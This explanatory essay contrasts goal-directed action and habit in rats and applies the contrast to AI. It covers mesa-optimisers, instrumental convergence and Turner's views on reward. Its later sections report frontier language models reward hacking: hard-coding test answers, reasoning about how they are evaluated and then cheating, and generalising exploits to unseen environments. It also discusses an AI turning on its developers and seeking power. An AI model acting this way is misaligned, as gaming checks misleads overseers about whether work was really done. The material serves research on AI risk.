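# When natural selection and animal learning produce flexible goal pursuit, and when they produce habits

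## Goal-directed actions, habits and the tests that separate them

A hungry rat in a laboratory chamber learns to press a lever that delivers food pellets, and psychologists have two explanations of why it keeps pressing. The older one, which goes back to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, is that each pellet strengthens a connection between the chamber and the movement. Eventually the chamber alone can trigger a press, even if the rat doesn't have the pellet in mind. The other explanation is that the rat has learned that pressing brings pellets, and it presses because it wants one. Nobody can tell which is right just by watching, because the rat presses and then eats in either case.

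A goal-directed action depends on knowing what the action brings about and on wanting that outcome now, as when a rat presses a lever because it wants the food pellet. If the chamber sets off the press whatever the pellet's current value to the rat, the press is a habit. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reviews evidence that rats do both, and that the same lever press can start as a goal-directed action and become a habit with long practice. The labels apply to a behaviour in a setting, not to an animal. *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* (Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues) describes an experiment by Gremel and Costa (2013) in which mice pressed a lever for a pellet as a goal-directed action in one context, and made essentially the same press for the same pellet as a habit in another.

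A rat's press counts as goal-directed only if the rat meets two conditions (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, 2018). It must know the contingency between pressing and the pellet, and it must be able to judge the pellet by its present needs and use that judgement to decide whether to press. Heyes and Dickinson call these a belief and a desire (*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, 1995).

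The action-outcome contingency is how much more likely the outcome is when the animal performs the action than when it does not:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose that a press in any given second brings a pellet with probability 0.05 and that pellets never arrive otherwise. Then ΔP, the difference between the probabilities of a pellet with and without a press, is 0.05. If pellets arrive with probability 0.05 in every second whatever the rat does, ΔP is 0, although some pellets will still arrive just after a press by chance. Experimenters can therefore manipulate each condition separately, by changing the pellet's value while keeping the contingency fixed, or the reverse.

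### Outcome devaluation

Testing how a rat responds to a change in the food's value takes three steps. First, the rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, with the lever removed, the experimenter makes the pellets unwanted, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by letting it eat some and injecting it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. Finally, the experimenter returns the lever and counts how often the rat presses it when no food is delivered.

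*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) reported the founding experiment. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one food and received another food that did not depend on pressing. The experimenters then used illness to give one group an aversion to the food it had earned and the control group an aversion to the free food. When tested without any food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general effect of illness cannot explain the difference. The rats must have stored something about which food the lever produced.

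The test has to withhold reward because a rat that earned the spoiled food could learn during the test that pressing now has a nasty result. It would then press less even if it had begun the test with no idea what the lever produced. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), thirsty rats performed two actions in sequence, a chain pull and a lever press in one order or the other, for a sucrose solution. Half were made ill with lithium chloride straight after their single sucrose session, and half six hours later, a delay that leaves the sucrose's value intact. In the unrewarded test, the two groups performed the first action of the sequence equally often. When the sucrose came back two days later, the rats that had been made ill straight after the session soon cut down on both actions. The rewarded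 test alone would have suggested that both actions had been sensitive to the sucrose's value all along.

Rats press less in any test without food, and injections and nausea may make them generally sluggish, so the comparison also needs an unpaired group, which gets the same food and injections but on separate days. In an example with invented press rates, two batches of rats both press 20 times a minute by the end of training, and the experimenter splits each batch into a paired and an unpaired group.

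| Invented presses per minute | End of training | Unpaired group at test | Paired group at test | Difference at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch A | 20 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Batch B | 20 | 14 | 13 | 1 |

In both batches, the missing food and the general after-effects alone reduce the unpaired rats' pressing from 20 to 14 times a minute. The paired rats in batch A press 8 times a minute less than the unpaired rats, and this difference is the devaluation effect. The paired rats in batch B would refuse a pellet, yet they press nearly as often as rats that still like pellets, so their pressing looks like habit. Without the unpaired group, their fall from 20 to 13 would have looked like sensitivity to the pellet's value. Even in batch A, where pressing is goal-directed, the paired rats still press 6 times a minute for a food they dislike, and some researchers interpret such remaining pressing as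 a habit working alongside the goal-directed action.

Feeding an animal one food to satiety allows a comparison between two actions within that animal. In *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, rats that had learned two actions, each for a different kind of pellet, spent an hour with 15 grams of one kind. They then had ten minutes with both actions available but neither rewarded. A rat acting for outcomes should favour the action that had earned the other kind. Afterwards, the experimenters offered both foods freely and weighed what the rats ate to confirm that the feeding had changed what they wanted. They then repeated the whole test after feeding the rats the other kind of pellet.

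### Contingency degradation and omission

Contingency degradation makes the action pointless without making the food less attractive. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the usual form, in which the animal learns to press for a food and the experimenter then presents the same food independently of pressing. With the figures used above, ΔP goes from 0.05 to 0. A rat that tracks how pressing affects its chance of getting food will press less, but one driven by a connection between chamber and press has little reason to change, since pellets still follow some presses and keep strengthening the connection.

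Free food also fills an animal up, which would reduce pressing by itself. *Controlling one's world*, a study of the primate prefrontal cortex, deals with this by giving free juice in two kinds of session. In one, the free juice is the same kind the animal is working for, and in the other it is a different kind. The animal gets extra juice in both, but the work is unnecessary only in the first.

An omission test makes the action counterproductive, so ΔP is negative. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, a reward arrived every 20 seconds without a press, but any lever press restarted the 20 seconds, so a mouse that pressed steadily got nothing. Over an hour, mice with limited training reduced their pressing and collected more rewards, while mice with extended training kept pressing at high rates. The two groups licked equally often, so a difference in eagerness to consume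 the reward probably does not explain the result. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* adds a control to a similar test in rats. Each press postponed the next pellet by 60 seconds, and every rat had a partner that received the same number of pellets at the same frequency, whether or not the partner pressed. The partner's pressing shows how much free pellets alone reduce the rate.

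Reward keeps coming during both of these tests, unlike in a devaluation test. This is a weakness because the animal can learn during the test, so a fall in pressing may partly reflect how quickly it learns the new arrangement.

Omission tests can also reveal behaviour that fits neither explanation of the rat's pressing. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that pecked at a light because the light had always signalled food. Once each peck cancelled the food, the light no longer predicted food and the pecking died out. When the bird stopped pecking, food followed the light again and the pecking returned. Their record shows two full cycles within 40 trials, and they report that such cycles can go on indefinitely. A bird that pecked to get food would be unlikely to start again after getting food by not pecking. Reward had not strengthened the peck either, since food came only when the bird did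 not peck. The bird pecks at the light simply because the light predicts food, which is Pavlovian conditioning.

### What a failed test can mean

Experimenters infer habit when an animal responds equally for a spoiled food and a good one, and Watson and colleagues think relying on this lack of difference is a serious problem. An animal may also respond this way because it never learned which action produces which food, because the test confuses it, or because it is trying things out now that the food has stopped. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* distinguishes three possible faults: the animal may lack the causal knowledge, lack the value, or have both and fail to combine them. None of these requires a strong habit. de Wit and colleagues make the same point about psychiatric patients who keep responding for outcomes they no longer need.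 The standard tests measure the balance between goal-directed and habitual control, so weak goal-directed control shifts the result in the same direction as strong habit.

Experimenters have been misled by rats that did not know the value of an outcome. Heyes and Dickinson report that making a hungry rat thirsty changes how hard it works for a sugar solution only if the rat has previously consumed both the solution and food pellets while thirsty, and so learned what they are worth to it in that state.

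Balleine and colleagues found something similar when they used illness to devalue sucrose. In their second experiment, all the rats received lithium chloride immediately after the sucrose session. Half then tasted sucrose again before the test and half tasted water. The rats that re-tasted sucrose performed the first action of the sequence less, so this action did depend on the outcome's value, although it had seemed insensitive to devaluation in the first experiment. Re-tasting made no difference to the second action, which was nearer the food. The researchers favour the explanation that expecting food directly influences actions close to it, whereas earlier actions depend on a value that the animal has to learn by tasting. Rescorla had earlier found devaluation effects without re-tasting, and Balleine and colleagues suggest that his rats' actions were closer to the food.

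Another limit of a devaluation test is that it covers only the outcome the experimenter devalued, which may be the wrong one. Watson and colleagues relay an example from De Houwer (2019) about regular cinema-goers who eat stale popcorn. Psychologists usually cite this as a habit triggered by the cinema. De Houwer replies that these people may think popcorn, stale or not, completes an evening at the cinema, in which case they eat it for a purpose that staleness does not affect. Taken to the extreme, this reply would make every behaviour goal-directed, since one can always invent another purpose. Watson and colleagues answer that extreme version with the example of a driver who sets out for a friend's house at the weekend and ends up at work.

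Group averages can also mislead. Pool and colleagues (2021), whose experiment Watson and colleagues discuss, tested people with food rewards. About a third responded clearly more for the food they still wanted than for the one they no longer wanted, while the rest responded about equally for both. The group average still showed a significant effect, so by the usual standard the whole sample counted as goal-directed.

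A diagnosis of habit is more convincing when several tests agree. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, Vandaele and colleagues (2017) put rats through contingency degradation and then gave them an aversion to the food. Neither changed the rate of lever pressing. The rats ate less of the food in both the home cage and the test chamber, so the aversion had carried over to the place where they pressed. These results don't show whether the rats had lost their knowledge of what the lever did. Bouton finds that a change of context or an unexpected reward can make a habitual press sensitive to devaluation again, which suggests that the habit overrides this knowledge rather than erasing it.

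### Model-based control, model-free control and the two loops

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from reward, has a distinction of its own that resembles this one. The agent's policy is the rule that fixes, for each situation, how likely it is to take each action. Under model-based control the agent chooses by predicting consequences with an internal model of its environment. It computes the value of a press by adding up the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

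V(press) = Σ P(outcome | press) × U(outcome)

where U is what the outcome is worth now. Under model-free control the agent keeps only a stored value Q for pressing and corrects it after each press according to the reward r that it received:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

where α sets the speed of learning. Say, again with invented figures, that one press in ten yields a pellet worth 1. After long training both methods value a press at about 0.1. Now illness makes the pellet worth −1. The model-based agent recalculates, gets −0.1 and stops before pressing again. The model-free agent still has 0.1 in store, because nothing has followed a press in the meantime. In a test without reward r is 0, and with α at 0.1 the first press lowers Q to 0.09, the next to 0.081, and so on. This slow decline is the same whether or not the pellet has lost its value, which is the pattern of batch B. If the test delivered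 pellets, r would sometimes be −1 and the model-free agent would learn to stop, and an observer could mistake it for a planner.

Because of this match, many researchers came to use "model-free" and "habitual" interchangeably, but the terms are not synonyms. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues point out in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making* that a model-free agent still compares actions by how much reward it expects from them, whereas a habit may involve no expectation of reward. They propose that a habit grows through repetition alone, so that an animal becomes more inclined to do whatever it has often done in the same situation. They simulated an agent that chose between action A, rewarded half the time, and action B, never rewarded, and swapped the reward rates after 1,000 trials. The part of the agent that learned values soon preferred B, but the habit part kept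 favouring A until the agent had chosen B consistently for a long time.

Miller and colleagues also point out that experimenters can disable the brain circuits for habits and goal-directed actions separately, while model-based and model-free computations seem to share most of their circuits, mainly in regions tied to goal-directed behaviour. They therefore place both computations on the goal-directed side. Other researchers may not accept this proposal, but even without it, failing a devaluation test does not show that an action relies on model-free values, because several other things also cause failure. The link between passing the test and model-based choice looks firmer. In *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, a small group of volunteers adjusted their choices after devaluation and also showed the pattern typical of model-based choice in a separate two-stage task.

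The term "model-free" can also mislead in machine learning, where it usually describes the rule that trains a network. We can't infer from it what the trained network computes when it acts. Learning can involve a slow process that shapes a system, called the outer loop, and faster learning that the system then does itself, called the inner loop. For a rat, natural selection is the outer loop, and learning about the lever is part of the inner loop. For an artificial network, the outer loop is the training that adjusts its weights. Some networks also have an inner loop, in which they adapt to a new task while their weights stay fixed.

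An outer loop can produce behaviour that serves an end well without anything inside the system representing that end. Heyes and Dickinson say that where selection has fitted an animal to its surroundings, its behaviour will look rational in natural situations even if no belief or desire lies behind it. One has to change the usual contingencies to distinguish this behaviour from behaviour that does depend on beliefs and desires. The same should hold for a network that performs well on tasks like those it was trained on.

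### Why the distinction matters for AI

Writers on AI risk often rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that resources, power and self-preservation are useful to agents with a wide range of final goals. The claim applies to systems that choose means to an end. An agent that predicts the consequences of its actions and ranks them by how well they serve a goal will tend to identify resources as useful, even if it was never rewarded for gathering them. A system that repeats what was rewarded in training does not make that evaluation. It may still gather resources, and do damage that way, if gathering them was rewarded before, but it would not arrive at the behaviour by reasoning from an unrelated goal. So it matters which kind of system training tends to produce.

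Goal-directed behaviour in the rat's sense is also much narrower than the ambition these arguments concern. The rat wants a pellet that is seconds away, in a chamber it knows. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, writes of "islands of practical rationality", meaning that an animal can have its own reasons for acting and still be tied to one kind of context. In the experiments of Balleine and colleagues, the two actions typically occurred within a couple of seconds of each other, yet a change in the value of the sucrose did not affect the earlier action until the rats had tasted the sucrose again. A devaluation test does not measure whether an animal would work towards something a month away, carry a goal from one setting into another, or protect its access to the lever. An AI system could pass the equivalent test on every task and still have no goal that extends beyond the end of the task.

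## The case that demanding environments produce flexible goal pursuit by default

Many arguments about AI risk start from the expectation that training will produce systems that pursue goals flexibly, even if nobody sets out to build one. The case for this comes from several authors, and in its strongest form it has four steps:

1. Developers train capable systems on tasks so varied that a system keeps meeting situations it has never seen, where a stored response is often wrong.
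2. A system that predicts what its possible actions would bring about, and picks the one that best serves the goal at hand, can use that one method on all of these tasks. The method is also far more compact than a separate response for every situation.
3. Training keeps the changes that raise a system's score across the tasks, and it tends to find compact solutions more easily than elaborate ones.
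4. So training on sufficiently varied and difficult tasks will tend to produce systems that search for means to ends, whether or not their developers intended it.

A rat that lives in one chamber with one lever can feed itself by pressing the lever out of habit. If it were put in a new maze every day, with different levers and foods, it would do better to learn what each lever did and work out a route to the food.

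Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, make a similar case for animals and machines. Wired-in behaviour takes less thought and works well when circumstances recur, but the more an agent relies on it, the less it can adapt when circumstances change. They also think agency makes a system more intelligent, because an agent that acts on its expectations discovers where those expectations are wrong. Their example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input. But the developers wrote its search procedure by hand, so the example shows that search is useful in such games, not that training produces search on its own.

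### Learned optimisers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give the most detailed argument that varied tasks lead to search. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, they call the network a mesa-optimiser (a learned optimiser).

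One argument starts from the premise that good performance always requires a certain amount of selection among possible policies, measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Training can do this selection in advance by tuning the network's responses, or the network can do it when it acts by searching for a good action. Tuning has to cover every situation that might come up, whereas a search only has to cover the current one.

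A toy model makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose an environment has N different instances, each needing a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. Building a network that can do x bits of its own search costs f(x) of them, and training spreads the rest over the N instances as tuning. Each instance then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that makes this sum largest. The table uses invented values, P = 10,000 and f(x) = x².

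| Instances (N) | Best amount of search (x) | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With ten instances, search adds almost nothing to what tuning achieves. With a thousand, tuning alone gives each instance only 10 bits, and it is better to use the whole budget for search.

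Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that their model makes many questionable simplifications, and two matter a lot here. First, they assume that f(x) doesn't depend on N, because they think a search algorithm looks much the same whatever it is applied to. If f(x) rose in proportion to N, the best x would be the same in every row, and diversity would no longer favour search. Second, they assume that no policy works for two instances. Real tasks overlap, and if one rule of thumb covers a hundred of them, the effective N is much smaller than the number of tasks.

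Hubinger and colleagues' argument from compactness applies even when the environment doesn't vary. A list of every turn in a long maze is longer than a general procedure for solving mazes, so a training process that strongly favours short descriptions might produce a general maze solver after seeing only one maze. They add that humans produce much of the data that networks learn from. Predicting people means reasoning about how they pursue goals, and a network that can do this might reuse the same machinery to pursue its own goals.

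They also describe pressures against learned search. Simple tasks such as tic-tac-toe need only a few rules. Developers of many systems in 2019 used vastly more computation to train a network than to run it, which favours working out heuristics in advance, as does a penalty on running time. Even where search would score best, training may not find it, because the usual methods improve a network in small steps and part of a search algorithm may be useless on its own. The authors expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and offered theoretical considerations rather than examples.

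### Usefulness and emergence

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses a looser notion, agentic planning. A system plans agentically if it uses a model of the world to choose and carry out plans that serve its objectives, or does something close enough that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. It doesn't need an explicit objective function. MuZero qualifies because it learns a model of each game it plays and plans with that model. Carlsmith leaves open whether AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, also qualifies.

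He gives most weight to the usefulness of planning. Running a business or a series of experiments means choosing actions by their likely results, often in new conditions with little room for trial and error. A system that couldn't do this would be severely limited. He also thinks that training a general planner and then adapting it may be the most efficient way to automate tasks that have little training data, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Finally, planning might emerge unintentionally. A network trained only to predict text could come to plan internally, and its designers might be unable to tell.

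Only the last of these arguments is strictly about what training does by default. If planning is useful, companies have a reason to build planners deliberately, which could be just as dangerous but doesn't show what an ordinary training run produces. But Carlsmith expects that the more useful planning is, the more often it will arise without anyone intending it.

Carlsmith is himself cautious about that connection. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need some ability because humans use it for the same task. In 2021, for example, he found it unclear whether the language models that wrote code did any high-level planning, which one might have expected writing complex code to require. The same reasoning could lead someone to conclude that a squirrel burying nuts is planning for the winter. Several systems could also plan in combination. For instance, one could propose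 business plans, another could predict earnings, and a third could check whether a panel of human judges would find the plan legal and ethical. Together they would pursue the company's profits, though none of them would need to do so individually. Carlsmith would find it a substantial source of comfort if planners turned out not to be uniquely useful.

A more guarded version of the case treats goal-directedness as a set of abilities that come in degrees. A fully goal-directed system understands that its behaviour affects the world, considers long plans, and chooses between them by their outcomes, including distant ones. It also commits to a single plan and revises it when circumstances change. Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee these abilities. A system trained to answer questions might answer some that no human can and still lack all of them, just as the human visual system does sophisticated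 processing without pursuing goals. For the abilities to develop, training has to reward them. It plausibly would in an open-ended environment where thinking ahead improves performance, especially if the system competes with others.

Even people who find this case persuasive have reason to doubt how much humans, the obvious precedent, support it. Evolution gave humans many useful short-term drives, including one towards power itself, so it is hard to tell how often people seek power because they have reasoned that it would serve some further goal. The human conquest of the world didn't require anyone to plan centuries ahead, only many people who each made a slightly better tool or explored a little further. Human power-seeking is therefore weak evidence that a capable planner would seek power as a means. Humans are better evidence that goals can extend beyond the conditions that produced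 them, since some people now devote their lives to effects centuries away, which selection never rewarded.

### What a competent agent must know about its world

A proof in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) supports part of the case. It shows that, under certain assumptions, an agent cannot succeed at a wide range of multi-step goals without learning how its environment works.

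Their environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. The probability P that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between two such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The bounded regret assumption is that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best policy, so δ is the agent's maximum failure rate relative to that policy.

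Given the policy of such an agent, anyone can calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.10 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 51, and about 0.03 at depth 501. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if it can meet its bound for long enough goals. For rare transitions, however, the error can be large relative to P.

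The extraction method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals and observe which it pursues. Suppose pressing a lever yields a pellet with probability 0.3. The agent must press it ten times, and it may aim either for at most r pellets or for more than r, signalling its choice with its first action. When r is 2, the chance of getting more than 2 pellets is 0.62, so a perfect agent chooses "more". When r is 3, the chance of getting at most 3 is 0.65, so it switches to "at most". The observer can infer from the switch that the median number of pellets in ten presses is 3, so the probability of a pellet per press must be close to 0.3. A less competent agent's switch gives a less precise estimate. If δ is 0.5, the switch could come at 2, 3 or 4.

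Richens and colleagues' result does not extend to agents that care only about the next step. To get a pellet immediately, an agent only has to know which action is most likely to deliver one. It behaves the same whether the better lever delivers a pellet 30 or 90 per cent of the time, so its choices don't reveal the probability. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect short-sighted agent's policy puts no useful limit on these probabilities. A model-free learner that chooses between two levers using stored preferences is roughly this kind of agent.

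The result also seems to hold when agents don't meet its assumptions. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which makes the formal bound uninformative, but the researchers still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. That error shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below 0.5, and to environments that the agent can't fully observe. It also shows that choices between two sequences of sub-goals are enough to recover the model.

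### From a recoverable model to a goal of one's own

Richens and colleagues note that their proof shows that the agent's policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. In the lever example, an agent could answer all ten questions correctly using a fixed routine for pressing and a table with ten entries, "more" for r from 0 to 2 and "at most" for r from 3 to 9. An observer could infer a probability of about 0.3 from the table, even though nothing in the agent would predict a pellet.

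Such a table works only because the questions are few. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so an agent competent at all of them could not plausibly store every answer and would have to compute them. The argument then depends on compactness, which favours short computations in general. The agent might use search, but it might instead use a set of heuristics that together contain the same information about the environment. The theorem doesn't establish which, so researchers have to look for planning inside trained networks directly.

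The theorem also assumes an agent that already succeeds at deep goals. It establishes what the agent must have learned, but not whether training on varied tasks produces that kind of agent.

Goal-directed action requires both knowledge and desire, and the theorem shows at most that the agent has the knowledge. The goal is an input to the agent's policy, and without one the agent might do nothing of interest. Carlsmith notes that a system can plan when given a task and have no objectives of its own the rest of the time. Chai and Railton describe present AI agents in much this way. In their example, a passenger chooses a driverless car's destination and the car works out the route.

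The learned-optimiser argument does explain how a system could acquire its own goal, because the objective that guides the search is inside the network and training shapes it only indirectly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody could tell which until it entered a maze with blue doors. The argument applies only if the network has learned to search for ways to achieve an objective, which is the point in dispute.

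However, an assigned goal may be enough to cause trouble, because instrumental convergence would apply to a planner regardless of who chose its goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most final goals, but its proof assumes an agent that already maximises expected utility. Even for such an agent, we can't always tell which option offers more power without knowing the agent's goals.

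## The case that training mostly produces habits and heuristics

The opposite expectation starts from what reward does to a network. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. One of the simplest such procedures, REINFORCE, changes the weights θ after each action by

Δθ = α × r × ∇ log π(a | s)

where r and α are again the reward and the speed of learning, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s. The last factor is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more likely.

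Suppose a network has a single weight, θ, and presses a lever for food pellets with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Each rewarded press adds α × r × (1 − p) to the weight, where α is the learning rate and r is the reward. If p starts at 0.5, and α and r are both 1, the first rewarded press raises p to 0.62. Once p reaches 0.99, another rewarded press adds only 0.01 to the weight. If training stops there and the pellets later turn bad, the network will press as often as before, because nothing in it represents the pellets.

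The case for habits applies the same reasoning to large networks. When tasks recur in much the same form, a routine that takes little computation can earn nearly all the available reward. A network that also predicted the outcome of each action would earn no more and would need more computation. The network is also likely to learn the routine first, because it is simpler. After that, training does not push the network towards representing outcomes, much as long practice can turn an animal's goal-directed action into a habit.

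A system trained this way on many tasks would be a collection of heuristics, each guiding its behaviour in situations like those where that heuristic had earned reward. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, consider this view as an objection to the idea that advanced AI will maximise a single goal. If the objection is right, a tendency to gather resources would appear only in certain contexts and would compete with other tendencies, so the system might never pursue power without limit.

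All of this depends on the routine being good enough. If it fails on a tenth of the tasks, a large network could still gain more reward by adding rules or by learning to predict outcomes, and the formula does not make either more likely.

### Turner's argument about reward

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), the essay most often cited for this view, makes a narrower claim than people tend to remember. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He argues that deep reinforcement learning will probably not produce agents that value reward above all else. He also argues that we should read a reward function as a reinforcement schedule that builds certain ways of thinking and acting into the network, not as a statement of how good outcomes are.

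Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is processing the rubbish and the bin, so reward strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish in the centre of view, grab it". The robot may later understand that the button causes reward, but Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but the robot has no reason to want that, because its training never reinforced decisions made for the sake of reward.

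Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. In Hubinger and colleagues' mazes, for example, an agent that sought red things would score as well as one that sought reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that try to maximise it.

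Theorems also guarantee that some learning algorithms converge on the policy with the highest reward. Turner thinks these theorems have little bearing on real agents, because they assume the agent explores everything. A person whose learning met their conditions would eventually travel across the world to take an extremely rewarding drug. Real learners don't try every action, and one that did would soon kill itself.

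This argument only partly supports the habit view, because Turner's robot has goals. He expects a sufficiently intelligent version to refuse to press the button because it would foresee that doing so would change what it cares about and leave rubbish uncollected. Such a robot would be planning to protect its current goals. So if Turner is right, we can't infer an agent's goal from its reward function, but the agent may still have one.

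He has since narrowed the essay's claims. It originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, but in November 2022 he withdrew this as not true in general. The formula's update makes the rewarded action more likely, and the quickest way to do that may be to strengthen a different part of the network from the one that produced the action. In 2023 he added that the essay concerns model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE.

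The follow-up *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* makes a more substantial correction. In 2022 Turner assumed that an agent early in training would not yet have learned about reward, so there would be no thoughts about reward to reinforce. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimisers more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously. He argues that when models hard-code the answers to a programming test, they are finding an unintended way to complete the task, which doesn't show that they value the reward signal itself.

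### How far learned behaviour carries

In 2019 the habit view had a good deal of direct support. Reinforcement learning agents then mostly repeated what had worked in their past experience, and they typically failed in situations unlike their training. This didn't look like a search for the best action. It also made it less plausible that an AI would, as some feared, behave well until it could safely turn on its developers, since turning on them would be something it had never done before.

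Training in episodes was another reason to doubt that such agents would develop long-term goals. An agent trained this way learns from complete attempts at a task, and it needs a great many of them. To learn to run a company, it would have to serve as chief executive from beginning to end, over and over. Developers would probably need a different training method for that job, and the resulting system might or might not pursue goals.

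Later systems generalise better, so the 2019 observation no longer holds in general. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* contrasts older agents, which usually found exploits by accident, with recent language models, which often reason about how they will be evaluated and then cheat in several steps. A commenter on Turner's follow-up similarly thinks that OpenAI's o3 wants to "solve the task" in some sense and will try strange things that training never explicitly rewarded, though probably only in certain kinds of coding work.

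In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning to train two language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. Both models then cheated more than before in environments they had never seen, and sometimes found new ways to do it, which an agent that only replayed old behaviour couldn't have done. But they often tried the first exploit they found and gave up, even where a little exploration would have revealed an easy one. If the models had learned a general drive for reward, they should have improved fairly evenly wherever reward was available, but their improvement was uneven.

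The researchers' best guess is that the models had learned a wide range of tricks and a weak drive to use them. They acknowledge that their training may have been too short or too narrow, and that more capable models might generalise further. The choice of model also seems to matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models generalise cheating from one coding problem to another much more readily than Qwen 3 models do. However, the GPT-OSS result came from training on examples, not reinforcement learning.

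### What AI may not inherit from evolution

Drexler (2026), in *The Resource Frame*, doubts that goal pursuit is the default for a different reason. He thinks we expect intelligent machines to have goals of their own because every intelligence we have met came from biological evolution. Evolution selects whole organisms, and one that fails to survive and reproduce passes nothing on. All of an animal's mental capacities therefore developed to serve survival and reproduction, and in this sense goal-directedness organises the whole organism.

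In machine learning, training keeps weights that lower the error on a task, and developers keep the architectures, datasets and training methods that produce useful systems. Neither process directly rewards a system for continuing to exist. Drexler lists several things that organisms must do and AI systems can do without, including reproducing, persisting over time and acting without a prompt. He describes goal-directedness in AI systems as "a range of learned patterns". A language model can reason about goals and behave as if it had them, partly because its training text contains many descriptions of people pursuing goals. It can also be highly capable while acting only when someone gives it a task. In Drexler's example, a system trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play it often, or at all.

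Drexler accepts that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, and that instrumental convergence follows for a system that really acts on final goals. He also accepts that reinforcement learning, imitation of humans or design choices could each produce such a system. But he claims that survival drives don't arise by default, and that developers can deal with learned patterns more easily than with drives on which everything else depends. He says he only has to show that some ways of building capable systems keep them under control, whereas his opponents must show that all of them fail. That may be enough to establish that safe designs exist, but it leaves open what companies will build.

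Drexler's argument is also more about autonomy than about habit. A system that waits for instructions may still plan carefully once it has them, and would then count as goal-directed in the sense used for rats. His contrast with animals needs some care too, because the goals he says organise biology are what natural selection favoured, and an animal can serve them without having any idea of them.

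### Squirrels and unintended drives

Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, use the squirrel, which hoards nuts by instinct, to argue for the danger. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), explains that ancestral squirrels with a slight instinct to hide nuts were a little more likely to survive the winter, and over generations the instinct grew into a compulsion. The squirrel needn't know that hoarding will provide food later. To hoard as part of a plan, it would need concepts of winter, food and mating and an understanding of how they connect, and its ancestors had to survive winters long before any brain could do this kind of planning.

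Squirrels' instinct to store nuts works, but not especially well. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a few studies in which squirrels failed to recover more than 70 per cent of their nuts, apparently because they mostly forgot where the nuts were. They add that beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore visible leaks that experimenters have made silent. A beaver that wanted a watertight dam would presumably plug the silent leaks too.

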